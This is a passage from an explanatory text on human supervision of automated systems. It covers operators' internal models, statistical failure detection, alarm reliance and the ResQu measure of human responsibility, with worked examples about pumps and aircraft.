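In a tracking task, the person has to respond within a second or so, but a large ship takes minutes to settle on a new course, and a chemical plant can take hours to respond to a change. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands studied how far models of manual control would apply to these slower systems.

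Veldhuyzen (1977), in *Modelling the human operator of slowly responding systems using linear models*, found that the crossover model could be applied to a helmsman steering a large ship. In this older and simpler model of manual control, people adjust their responses so that they and the vehicle together correct any error at a rate proportional to its size, after a short delay. Steering a ship is slow, but it is still a single task with a clear error to correct.

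Supervising a plant involves several kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score can hide a model's failure to predict some of them. Kok and Vanwijk (1977), also at Delft, proposed fitting a model of the supervisor with several measures of error, each linked to one aspect of behaviour and one part of the model. If the model predicted an operator's control actions well but the timing of their glances badly, researchers would know which part to change. Kok and Vanwijk argued that this method would make the parameters easier to adjust, though that would not show that the model is right.

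In 1990, after the Delft work, *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* still listed slowly responding systems, highly automated systems and operators without full training among the areas where models of manual control needed further work. The waterworks responds slowly and is highly automated, and some of its operators will be new.

The model's equations suggest why it has difficulty with slow processes. If a signal's correlation with its present value falls to 37 per cent after 1 second, the filter equations predict that a person who watched it continuously, using only the pointer's position, would know its value to within about 47 per cent of its standard deviation. If the fall takes 100 seconds, the figure is about 16 per cent. When the process is slower, the filter can average out the observation noise over a longer time, and the delay and the lag of the hand matter less.

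The limits that Kleinman and his colleagues measured in tracking tasks hardly restrict the operator of a slow process. That operator's performance depends more on how often they check the process, whether they wait for the last correction to take effect, and how well they understand the plant. The model's good fit to tracking data is little help in predicting any of these.

### If the internal model is wrong

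The filter gives the best estimate only if the internal model is correct. In the one-variable case, the operator has to know *a*, *b*, *Q* and *R*. In a real plant, they would have to know how every part affects every other, and how large the usual disturbances are. Few operators, and no trainees, know a plant that well.

Suppose *Q* is really 3.2 for the drifting pump, but the operator believes the pressure is very steady and behaves as though *Q* were 0.05. Their gain then settles at 0.2 instead of 0.8, so they attribute most of each change in the reading to gauge error. They believe the error in their estimate has a standard deviation of 0.045 bar, but it is actually 0.24 bar. For an operator with no internal model, who believed each reading, it would be 0.1 bar. A bad internal model can therefore produce larger errors than having no model, and it also makes this operator far too confident.

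Baron acknowledges that assuming a perfect internal model is a limitation, and reports that the assumption works well for trained operators but causes problems with novices. This defence is reasonable for the tasks the researchers tested, because the participants had practised with one simple vehicle whose behaviour never changed and could learn how it behaved. Operators of a power station, however, may work for years without seeing some of its possible states.

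Kleinman and Baron reply, more technically, that motor noise is in some respects equivalent to an imperfect internal model. The noise does make the filter less certain about the effects of control actions, but it is random and averages out over time, whereas the operator who thinks the pressure is steady makes the same kind of mistake at every reading. Adding noise to the model would make the simulated operator less confident and more reliant on the gauge, which is the opposite of this operator's fault.

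A modeller can instead deliberately give the simulated operator a wrong internal model, using one set of equations for the process and another for the operator's beliefs about it. The second set is hard to choose. False beliefs chosen to fit the data explain as little as goals chosen that way, so the researcher needs independent evidence of what the operator believes.

Sheridan proposed a way to obtain such evidence in his 1984 report. He separates knowledge, meaning how specific a person's expectations are, from calibration, meaning how well those expectations match the truth. Someone who is certain which of four equally likely states a pump is in has 2 bits of knowledge, even if they are wrong. One of his measures of miscalibration is the relative entropy,

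*C* = sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the operator gives to each state and *q* is the true probability. If an operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a valve is sticking and the true chance is 40 per cent, *C* is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1), or about 0.45 bits. Perfect calibration gives zero.

If the operator assigns zero probability to a state that can occur, *C* is infinite. Sheridan considers this appropriate, because under Bayes's rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. An operator who is sure that a valve cannot stick will always find another explanation for the readings. The measure works best for a short list of possible states. Asking an operator about the many constants in a full set of process equations would be much harder.

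### Seeing the automation's commands

Someone steering by hand knows what command they have just given, apart from motor noise, but a supervisor often sees only the result of the automation's command. That command is *u* in the filter equations, and the supervisor has to guess it before making a prediction.

Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, asked what a supervisor would gain from receiving the command as well. They began with a simulated controller following a moving target. The controller's command is proportional to the gap between the target and the output, as they were 0.14 seconds earlier:

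*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ × [*r*(*t* − 0.14) − *y*(*t* − 0.14)]

Here *r* is the target, *y* is the output and *K*ₚ is the strength of the controller's response. An observer who sees only the output has to assume that the controller is keeping it close to the target, and use *y* as the estimate of *r*. One who also sees the command can divide it by *K*ₚ to recover the gap between target and output, then add that gap to the output. This estimate is close to where the target was 0.14 seconds ago. In the simulation, it reduced the typical error by 30 per cent, from 0.66 to 0.46. The observer needs an internal model of the controller with the correct value of *K*ₚ.

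The researchers then tested ten people aged 20 to 26. An experimenter played the automation, using a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets and occasionally switching between them. The participant saw the cursor and all three targets, and pressed a key to show which one the experimenter was following. In one condition, the participant had no access to the experimenter's joystick command. In another, they saw a second joystick moving with the experimenter's, and in a third, they rested a hand on it and felt it move.

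| Access to the command | Time with the right target selected | Average delay in selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

When the conditions were compared in pairs, the only significant difference was that between feeling the joystick and seeing it, and only in accuracy. The experiment therefore does not establish that feeling the command is better than having no access to it. However, it may have understated the benefit of feeling the command, because the experimenter happened to follow the targets most closely when participants had no access, which made the task easier in that condition.

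Two other factors could have contributed to the difference of 3.6 percentage points between touch and sight. Participants practised the task while feeling the joystick and without any access to the command, but not while watching the joystick. The experimenter's tracking was also slightly worse in the trials where participants watched the joystick.

Divided attention could be another reason why watching the joystick did not help. Some participants said they ignored it, and others found it distracting. With two independent readings of the same quantity, the filter's remaining variance is 1/(1/*M* + 1/*R*₁ + 1/*R*₂). If *M* is 4 and both readings have a variance of 1, the second reading lowers the remaining variance from 0.8 to 0.44. But if the operator must split attention equally between them, each reading's variance doubles to 2 and the remaining variance is 0.8, the same as with one reading.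 Touch might avoid this loss if it draws less on the attention that the eyes need.

An earlier model also improved when it included an additional sense. In 1977 Levison and Junker compared people controlling the roll of a simulator with and without feeling its motion. They accurately predicted the effects of motion with the optimal control model by adding it to the list of things the person could perceive. Those people were steering, however, and nobody in either study was looking for a fault.

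The command may be most useful to a supervisor when the automation is compensating for a fault. If pump C develops a slow leak, its controller speeds up the motor and keeps the gauge at 5.0 bar. An operator who can also see the motor's speed rise slowly from 60 to 85 per cent has evidence of the leak while the pressure is still normal. An operator who sees only the gauge gets no sign of it until the motor reaches full speed and the pressure starts to fall.

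## Noticing that something has failed

When a gauge shows 5.5 bar and the operator's internal model predicted 5.0, the residual of 0.5 bar may be the first sign that the pump or its gauge has failed. But a healthy pump occasionally produces a large residual too, so one reading is rarely enough to tell. If the failure is real, it can do damage while the operator waits for more readings.

Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, divide the observer's work into two stages. First, a Kalman filter produces the residuals. Then the observer adds up the evidence in them and reports a failure when the total crosses a threshold. The second stage comes from sequential analysis, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for choosing between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance.

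### Adding up the evidence

As long as the process is running normally and the internal model is correct, the residuals average zero and each is independent of the ones before it. Dividing them by their standard deviation gives them a variance of 1. Suppose a failure would shift their average from 0 to *m* and leave the variance unchanged. The evidence in a single residual *r* is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that residual is after a failure than in normal running:

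evidence = *mr* − *m*²/2

If the standard deviation is 0.2 bar for the operator's prediction and 0.1 bar for the reading, the residuals have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22 bar. A residual of 0.5 bar is then 2.24 standard deviations. If the operator is looking for a failure that shifts the average residual by one standard deviation, this reading adds 2.24 − 0.5 = 1.74 units of evidence, which means the reading is 5.7 times as likely after such a failure as in normal running. Because the residuals are independent, the operator can add up the evidence from successive readings.

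Wald linked the threshold to the two kinds of error. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and *β* the acceptable chance of a miss, the observer should report a failure when the total reaches approximately

ln((1 − *β*)/*α*)

and conclude that all is well when it falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)). Between the two, the observer takes another reading. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of a miss, the thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3. Halving the chance of a false alarm raises the upper threshold to 5.2.

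After a failure shifts the average residual from 0 to 1, the evidence grows by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it reaches a threshold of 4.5 in about nine readings. In normal running, the evidence falls by an average of 0.5 per reading.

That fall delays detection in monitoring, where a failure can begin after hours of normal running. After 100 normal readings the total would be about −50, and a failure would need 109 readings to bring it up to 4.5. Gai's doctoral thesis, *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (1975), which sets out the model in full, uses a remedy that Chien proposed in 1972, in which the observer resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. This loses nothing, because the observer does not have to report that the process is normal.

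With resetting, however, the test never ends in favour of normal running, so even a healthy pump will cross the threshold eventually. The false-alarm rate is then a matter of how long the operator waits between false alarms. A standard approximation gives these averages for the pump:

| Threshold | Readings needed to detect the failure | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 120 |
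| 4.5 | 9.3 | 560 |
| 6.0 | 12.3 | 2,600 |

Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6 adds three readings to the time it takes to detect a failure, but cuts the rate of false alarms by more than three quarters. Gai raises the threshold this way to offset the extra false alarms that resetting causes.

### Small and gradual failures

If the operator knows how large the failure will be, the evidence grows by *m*²/2 per reading, where *m* is the size of the shift. A failure half as large therefore takes four times as long to detect. With a shift of 0.5, the evidence grows by 0.125 per reading and takes about 36 readings to reach 4.5, compared with about 9 for a shift of 1.

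How quickly an operator notices a failure depends on how often they look. Under the sampling theorem, readings at pump D can be up to 100 seconds apart. Nine readings at that rate take 15 minutes, so a schedule frequent enough to follow the pressure may be much too slow to catch a fault.

A gradual failure produces little evidence at first. Suppose the average residual rises by 0.1 at each reading, and the operator is looking for a shift of 1. For the first five readings, the evidence from each is zero or negative on average, and resetting keeps the total at about zero. After that, the total grows by 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3 and so on, and reaches 4.5 at the fourteenth reading. Random fluctuations will make the actual total larger or smaller.

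The filter can also hide a failure by adapting to it. Suppose a pump's pressure normally stays where it is, the operator's gain is 0.8, and the gauge suddenly starts to read one unit too high. The first residual is 1 on average, but the operator then moves the estimate most of the way towards the false reading, so the next residuals average 0.2 and 0.04, and the evidence soon disappears. If instead half of any departure from the target pressure normally dies out between readings, the operator expects the high reading to fall, and the residual settles at 56 per cent of the gauge's error. Gai's equations include this weakening of the signal.

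The time pilots take to respond to a malfunction can vary widely. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, describes a simulator experiment in which Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots several kinds of malfunction in 1997. The pilots responded within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds when a fault rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second, but took between 12.7 and 263 seconds when the attitude indicator drifted slowly.

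### Testing the model

Gai tested the model on two graduate students from the laboratory, who watched a horizontal bar moving randomly up and down a screen. In each trial, the bar's average position shifted by 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations of its normal movement. The students pressed one button for an upward shift and another for a downward one. The shift happened gradually over a second so that a sudden jump would not reveal it.

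Gai first looked for a critical size of residual that might have triggered each response. The residuals at those moments, after allowing for reaction time, had nothing special about them. This suggested that the students were accumulating evidence. If they added up the residuals and responded at a fixed total, their detection times should be roughly inversely proportional to the size of the shift. The predicted times here follow that rule, with one constant fitted to each student:

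| Shift (standard deviations) | Student A.C., measured | Predicted | Student B.C., measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.9 s | 22.4 s | 17.0 s | 16.9 s |
| 1 | 11.5 s | 11.2 s | 7.5 s | 8.4 s |
| 2 | 5.2 s | 5.6 s | 4.2 s | 4.2 s |
| 3 | 4.2 s | 3.7 s | 3.1 s | 2.8 s |

Gai found no statistically significant departure from the rule. The full model also fitted the averages well, but Gai had chosen its constants by trial and error and taken the false-alarm rate from the students' own responses.

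Gradual shifts provided another test. If the average drifts at a constant speed, the accumulated residual grows with the square of time, so a drift six times as fast should cut the detection time by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. One student's average detection time fell from 12.3 to 5.3 seconds and the other's from 13.2 to 5.7, a factor of 2.3 in both cases. Under a rule based on the latest reading alone, the difference would be much larger, because the faster drift reaches any given size in a sixth of the time.

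In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall let observers choose how many observations to take before deciding whether a signal was present. The observers seemed able to combine their observations optimally, but some common training procedures led them to use a less efficient method.

In another of Gai's sessions, each trial lasted ten seconds. The students detected the smallest shift in 4.4 and 4.8 seconds on average, instead of 20.9 and 17.0. They knew that every trial contained a shift, and Gai could reproduce their times by assuming that they accepted a higher risk of a false alarm as the end of the trial approached. But the shifts began 3.5 to 4.5 seconds into the trial, so no detection could take more than 6.5 seconds. This limit would have lowered the averages even if the students had not changed their threshold.

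Gai then applied the model to automatic landings in a Boeing 707 simulator. A former Air Force pilot and a non-pilot with long experience of the simulator watched the instruments. In nine runs out of ten, either the airspeed indicator or the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its approach path, developed an error. One participant took 20.8 seconds on average to detect the smallest airspeed error and 6.3 seconds to detect the largest. The other took 25.4 and 8.2 seconds. They detected glide slope errors in 5 to 16 seconds.

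The real aircraft's equations were too complicated for anyone to keep in mind, so Gai gave the simulated observer a simplified version with eight state variables. In their 1977 paper on this work, *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, Gai and Curry represent the sharing of attention between instruments as added noise, as Levison and colleagues had done.

With the laboratory values for noise and expected failure size, the predictions fitted the first set of landings fairly well. This is better evidence than the laboratory fit, although each average came from only about five runs. In a second set, the errors built up gradually, with a time constant of 20 seconds, and the first participant's average detection time for the smallest airspeed error rose to 62.4 seconds. Gai had to adjust the expected failure size to fit these results.

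### If the failure is not the one expected

The participants in these experiments knew a great deal about the failures, which operators of a real plant rarely do. The students knew that each trial contained exactly one shift, of one of four equally likely sizes, and had seen examples. The people in the simulator knew which two instruments could fail and had watched each one fail.

The model makes a similar assumption, because the observer must choose a value for *m* before adding up any evidence. If the failure turns out to be different, the evidence may grow at the wrong rate or in the wrong direction. These are the results for an operator who expects the residuals to shift from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold of 4.5:

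| What actually happens | Average evidence from each reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The residuals shift to 2 | 1.5 | Detection after about 3 readings |
| They shift to 1 | 0.5 | Detection after about 9 readings |
| They shift to 0.5 | 0 | Detection only through chance fluctuations |
| They shift to −1 | −1.5 | Almost no chance of detection |
| The gauge sticks at the predicted value | −0.5 | No detection |

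Expecting a smaller shift makes the operator more sensitive to small failures. Gai also handles shifts in the wrong direction by having the operator run two tests at once, one for a rise and one for a fall. But neither test can detect the stuck gauge, because its residuals are zero, and zero residuals count in both tests as evidence that nothing has failed.

To detect this fault, the operator needs the right hypothesis, which more readings cannot provide. An operator who had considered stuck gauges could detect it almost at once from the same readings. Suppose this operator runs a third test, for residuals whose standard deviation has shrunk to a tenth of its normal value. Each residual of zero adds ln 10, or 2.3, units of evidence, and two are enough to cross the threshold.

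Pilots have similar difficulty noticing when an autopilot stops working. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, Vreuls and colleagues gave pilots autopilots that either stopped working or steered the aircraft slowly off course, at a quarter of a degree a second. The pilots missed 39 of the 216 autopilots that stopped but only 5 of the 216 that drifted. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that an autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect that one was drifting. An aircraft may stay on course after its autopilot stops until a disturbance needs correcting, so the instruments can look normal at first.

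### Controlling or watching

Researchers disagreed about whether failures are easier or harder to notice when automation takes over the controls from the operator. Laurence Young found in the 1960s that people who were only watching a system took two to five times as long to detect a change in it as people who were controlling it. Ephrath and Curry's experiment in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977) found the opposite.

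In a study described by Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the ground. They controlled both the sideways and the up-and-down motion, only one of them, or neither, and the autopilot controlled the rest. There were three levels of wind, and a failure could affect either motion. The pilots took longer to detect failures in a motion they were controlling by hand, and missed some of them, but they detected every failure in a motion the autopilot was controlling.

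Controlling by hand also gave the pilots the most work, and Ephrath at first attributed the difference largely to workload. But detection times did not rise steadily with workload, so Ephrath and Curry concluded that controlling also affected detection in some other way.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, set out to explain the conflicting results. Five students in flight training followed a moving target on a screen with a cursor, or watched an autopilot do it. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot so that its tracking errors were as large as each student's own. The failure was a sudden change in the controls, which made the joystick mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. The students had six seconds to pull a trigger before the controls returned to normal. In some trials, they also had to keep an unstable marker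 centred with the other hand.

The students detected failures significantly faster when they were controlling the cursor (*p* < 0.001), and all five showed the same difference. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate than when they were watching, on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. The proportions of failures detected, averaged over the five students, differ more noticeably:

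| Other work | Controlling | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% |
| Easier side task | 40% | 64% |
| Harder side task | 35% | 52% |

With no side task, the students gave false alarms in 12 per cent of the six-second intervals without a failure when they were controlling, and 14 per cent when they were watching. They missed about half of the failures in the system they were controlling. The average delay covers only the failures they detected, so missing the harder ones could have made them look faster.

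Wickens and Kessel found some signs that controlling gave the students a real advantage in the first moments after a failure. When the students were controlling, detections built up quickly for a little over a second and then more slowly, whereas they built up at a steady rate when the students were watching. Wickens and Kessel think the students made the early detections by feel, because a person whose controls have changed starts to move the joystick differently and can feel this before the error on the screen becomes obvious. The students' joystick movements became faster after a failure, but the speed of the movements was only weakly related to how soon each student responded.

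Later experiments by the same researchers, which Gawron summarises, give this explanation mixed support. Removing the joystick's resistance should have weakened the feeling in the hand, but it did not make detection worse. In another experiment, mental arithmetic interfered with detection when people were watching, and a second tracking task interfered when they were controlling. That result fits the idea that people detect failures partly through their own movements when they are controlling.

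The type of failure could explain much of the conflict with Ephrath and Curry. The failures in their study gradually pushed the aircraft off its path but did not change how it responded to the controls. A pilot could correct the error as if wind had caused it, and would feel nothing unusual through the controls. Higher workload is a less convincing explanation on its own, because Wickens and Kessel found that a side task did not reduce the speed advantage of controlling. William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps people detect failures if it provides useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and otherwise hinders detection.

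Noticing a failure also depends on whether the controller being watched, human or automatic, adapts to it. Young's watchers saw the display of another person, who adapted to the change and so removed much of the visible error. The autopilot in the Wickens and Kessel experiment did not adapt, so the error stayed on the screen. Many automatic controllers do compensate for faults, as pump C's does for its leak, so an operator supervising one is in much the same position as Young's watchers.

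Operators also tend to have other work. Gawron cites a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people did two other tasks by hand while looking after an engine display. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they handled the display themselves, but less than 40 per cent when they monitored an automated system that handled it.

### From detection to diagnosis

After detecting a failure, an operator still has to find out which part to repair. Frank Laritz studied this step in a 1983 master's thesis at MIT, which Sheridan describes in his 1984 report. Five people experimented with a "black box", a network of resistors with two inputs and two outputs. Four of the resistors could fail. The participants could set the inputs, choose a failure or normal operation, and see the outputs. They then wrote rules for recognising each failure.

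The rules used ordinary words. One participant, JR, wrote that if input A was high, input B was low and output D was significantly greater than output C, the first resistor had failed. Words like "high" have no sharp limits, so Laritz represented them as fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. Each participant drew curves showing how well each word fitted each value.

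A computer then applied the rules. Suppose that in one case A is "high" to a degree of 0.8, B is "low" to a degree of 0.6, and D is "significantly greater" than C to a degree of 0.9. The rule requires all three conditions, so it is only as true as the least true of them, 0.6. If the conditions were joined by "or", the computer would use the largest value. In the simplest version, the computer reported the failure whose rule was most true, or no failure if no rule was true enough. Laritz also tried two other ways of combining the results.

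Each participant's rules were tested on 13 cases. Five were of the kind the participants had studied, with either one completely broken resistor or none. The other eight were new, four with two broken resistors and four with one partly failed resistor. JR's rules gave the right answer in all 13 cases with every method. Another participant's rules scored 6, 10 or 11, depending on the method, and the other three participants' rules scored in between.

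JR's success on the new cases shows that rules learned from simple failures can sometimes work for other failures. But the scoring was generous. When two resistors were broken, the computer had to name only one, so picking one of the four at random would have been right half the time.

Laritz then wrote rules for a more complicated network with eight possible failures. The rules identified all nine of the cases he had studied, including normal running. They identified at best 22 of 36 cases involving kinds of failure he had not studied, made up of 18 of the 28 pairs of broken resistors and 4 of the 8 partial failures. That is still much better than guessing, which would have named one of the two broken resistors in about 7 of the 28 pairs. Further work on the rules brought little improvement.

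Some of the errors would have misled a repairer. With the simplest method, the computer blamed resistor 4 when resistors 6 and 7 had failed, and reported no failure when 5 and 7 had. Two faults together can look like a different fault or like normal operation. Sheridan concludes that such rules cannot be expected to work very well in a complex system if the person who wrote them has never experienced the failures. The experiment tested written rules applied by a computer, so it does not show how well the participants would have diagnosed the new failures. A person could have noticed that a case fitted none of the rules and investigated further.

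Jens Rasmussen, whose work Sheridan discusses, distinguished two ways of searching for a fault. In symptomatic search, the operator compares what they see with a set of known patterns, as Laritz's rules do. In topographic search, the operator looks through the system for a part that stands out. At the waterworks, the operator might compare the pressure, motor speed and flow at each pump with their normal values. Topographic search takes more time, but it can locate a fault the operator has never seen, as long as they know how the system normally runs.

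Rouse noticed that people searching for faults look for evidence that supports their suspicion and pay little attention to evidence against it. For example, someone who wrongly suspects a resistor could learn more from a test showing that it works than from another symptom consistent with its failure.

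## Deciding whether to rely on alarms and automation

An alarm gives the operator a second source of evidence about a failure, but it can also be wrong. Suppose a pump has failed in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm sounds for 99 per cent of failed pumps and 2 per cent of healthy ones. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 failed pumps and 1,998 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or about 5 per cent, are for pumps that have failed.

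Bayes's rule gives the same result for any alarm:

chance of failure after an alarm = *pH*/(*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is the chance of failure before the alarm (the base rate), *H* is the proportion of failures that set off the alarm, and *F* is the proportion of healthy checks that set it off. When failures are rare, better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are genuine. Even if the alarm caught every failure, less than 5 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

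An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth responding to. At pump D, inspecting the seal was worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeded 1.2 per cent, so the operator should inspect it after every alarm. Shutting the pump down takes more evidence than the alarm alone. If a needless shutdown costs $500 and a timely one saves $5,000, the operator should shut down only when the chance of failure exceeds 9 per cent.

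### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how the operator should combine that evidence with the alarm. In its basic form, the theory concerns a single reading, whereas Gai's observers accumulated evidence over many. Readings from healthy and failed pumps follow two overlapping bell curves. The sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The operator acts when a reading is at least *β* times as likely after a failure as in normal running, where *β* is the criterion. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures accuracy and bias separately and applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

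Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the criterion that earns the most on average:

*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a needless shutdown)/(saving from a timely one)

The operator should then act on readings more than *d*′/2 + ln *β*/*d*′ standard deviations above the healthy average. When the alarm sounds, the operator replaces *p* with the new chance of failure, which lowers the criterion. When it stays silent, the criterion rises. For an operator whose own readings have a sensitivity of 2, the results are:

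| Alarm | Chance of failure | *β* | Reading needed for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fitted | 0.1% | 100 | 3.3 standard deviations above normal |
| Sounding | 4.7% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Silent | 0.001% | 9,800 | 5.6 |

Moving the criterion in this way is worth far more than either relying on the readings alone or obeying every alarm:

| Rule | Failures caught | Needless shutdowns per 1,000 checks | Net saving per 1,000 checks |
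|---|---|---|---|
| Use own readings, with no alarm | 10% | 0.5 | $240 |
| Shut down at every alarm | 99% | 20 | −$5,040 |
| Move the criterion with the alarm | 73% | 1.8 | $2,790 |

An operator who follows the best rule shuts the pump down after only 12 per cent of alarms, so a low response rate is poor evidence that an operator is neglecting alarms.

These figures assume that the alarm and the operator make independent errors. If the alarm uses the same gauge as the operator, a faulty gauge misleads both, and checking the reading adds little. The theory also assumes that a pump has either failed or not. Parasuraman and colleagues question this division, which fits a broken seal better than a bearing that wears gradually.

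### Setting an alarm for a pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treat the alarm and the operator as one detection system, in which the two monitor noisy channels that are partly correlated with each other. They show that the alarm threshold that gives the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone, which designers usually choose, is not the best for the alarm and operator together.

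Suppose the pump's alarm is only as sensitive as the operator, with a *d*′ of 2 for each. If the designer sets the threshold as if the alarm would shut the pump down by itself, the alarm catches 10 per cent of failures, and the alarm and operator together save about $580 per 1,000 checks. Lowering the threshold until the alarm catches half the failures raises the saving to about $1,100, because the operator can reject most of the extra false alarms.

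This gain depends on the operator having time to examine 23 alarms per 1,000 checks instead of fewer than one. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. A heavier workload can also make the operator less accurate, as it did in the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer groups the influences on both into normative, task and operator factors.

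Bayes's rule may explain why the two responses can change separately. Halving the pump alarm's false alarm rate raises the chance that an alarm is genuine from 4.7 to 9.0 per cent, but hardly changes the chance of a failure during silence. Halving its misses halves the chance of a failure during silence, but leaves the chance that an alarm is genuine at 4.7 per cent. A designer should therefore reduce false alarms to get operators to respond faster, and reduce misses to let them look away safely. An operator who relies on silence also needs to know that the alarm is working.

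In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students perform a visual detection task with a two-state warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but continued to respond to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging.

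People can also make too little use of a good alarm. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. The students judged whether rectangles were intact or defective, while a red or green light showed a computer's verdict. They lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting an intact one. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, and the researchers varied how far the two groups' lengths overlapped to give each student a sensitivity of 1 or 2.3. Every student made 100 judgements with a computer of each sensitivity, and the researchers scored the last 50.

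The gap between a student's cutoffs under the red and green lights shows how much the student used the computer's verdict:

| Student's *d*′ | Computer's *d*′ | Best gap between cutoffs | Actual gap | Best joint *d*′ | Actual joint *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

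With the better computer, the less accurate students moved their cutoffs only half as far as they should have. The students and computer together had a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the computer's 2.3 alone, so the students would have done better to follow the light every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their ability. On a seven-point scale, the students rated it only 0.8 points lower than the accurate students rated theirs.

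In both experiments, people's adjustments were too small. Students with a worthless warning should have ignored it, and students with a very good one should have given it more weight. Earlier research describes a "sluggish" strategy, in which people move their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests that account.

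The quality-control task is a weak guide to rare failures. Forty per cent of the items were defective, so 82 per cent of the better computer's red lights were correct, compared with 5 per cent of the pump's alarms. The students also had many chances to learn how good the light was, whereas an operator who sees one real failure a year cannot learn the alarm's detection rate from experience.

### How much the operator contributes

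A person may have the final decision and still do almost exactly what the automation recommends. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu for short, measures how much of the operator's behaviour the automation's verdict leaves unexplained:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*)

*X* is the operator's action and *Y* is the automation's verdict. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how unpredictable the action is, in bits. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible actions, where *p* is each action's probability. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains once the verdict is known. The ratio *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*) is 0 if the verdict completely determines the action, and 1 if the two are independent.

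An ideal decision-maker with the less accurate student's ability and the better computer rejects 98.1 per cent of items under a red light and 1.3 per cent under a green one. Red lights appear for 42.5 per cent of items, so the entropy of the action once the light is known is 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101 = 0.116 bits. Without knowing the light, it is 0.983 bits. Responsibility is therefore 0.116/0.983, or 12 per cent. The student can overrule any verdict, but even ideal use of that power raises the proportion of correct decisions only from 87.5 to 87.8 per cent.

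Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that identifies targets but leaves a person to decide whether to engage them. When the person and the weapon have the same priorities and the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's responsibility falls below 20 per cent. The result is the same whether the person must authorise each attack or can only veto it. However, the model ignores time. If the person responds too slowly, the attack goes ahead when they can only veto it, but not when they must authorise it. Douer and Meyer argue that requiring a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control, and may expose people to blame for outcomes they could barely influence.

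Greater sensitivity does not always give the automation more influence. The pump alarm in the opening example has a *d*′ of 4.4 against the operator's 2, yet the operator's responsibility is 44 per cent. The alarm sounds on much weaker evidence than the operator should require to shut the pump down, so the operator still has to judge whether each alarm warrants a shutdown. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave the better computer a much lower threshold for showing red, which raised the predicted responsibility of a less accurate person from 12 to 73 per cent.

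The students' actual responsibility was close to the prediction in most conditions. The exception was the less accurate students with the better computer, whose responsibility was 46 per cent instead of the predicted 12. Their extra influence made their decisions worse. An operator who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would have 100 per cent responsibility, because the formula counts anything the automation does not explain as a human contribution. A designer should therefore check how much the operator influences the outcome and whether that influence improves it.

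The measure is also an average over many decisions. An operator with 12 per cent responsibility overall may fully determine the outcome on the one occasion when they overrule the automation, so the figure cannot show who was to blame for a particular accident.

### Trust from one trial to the next

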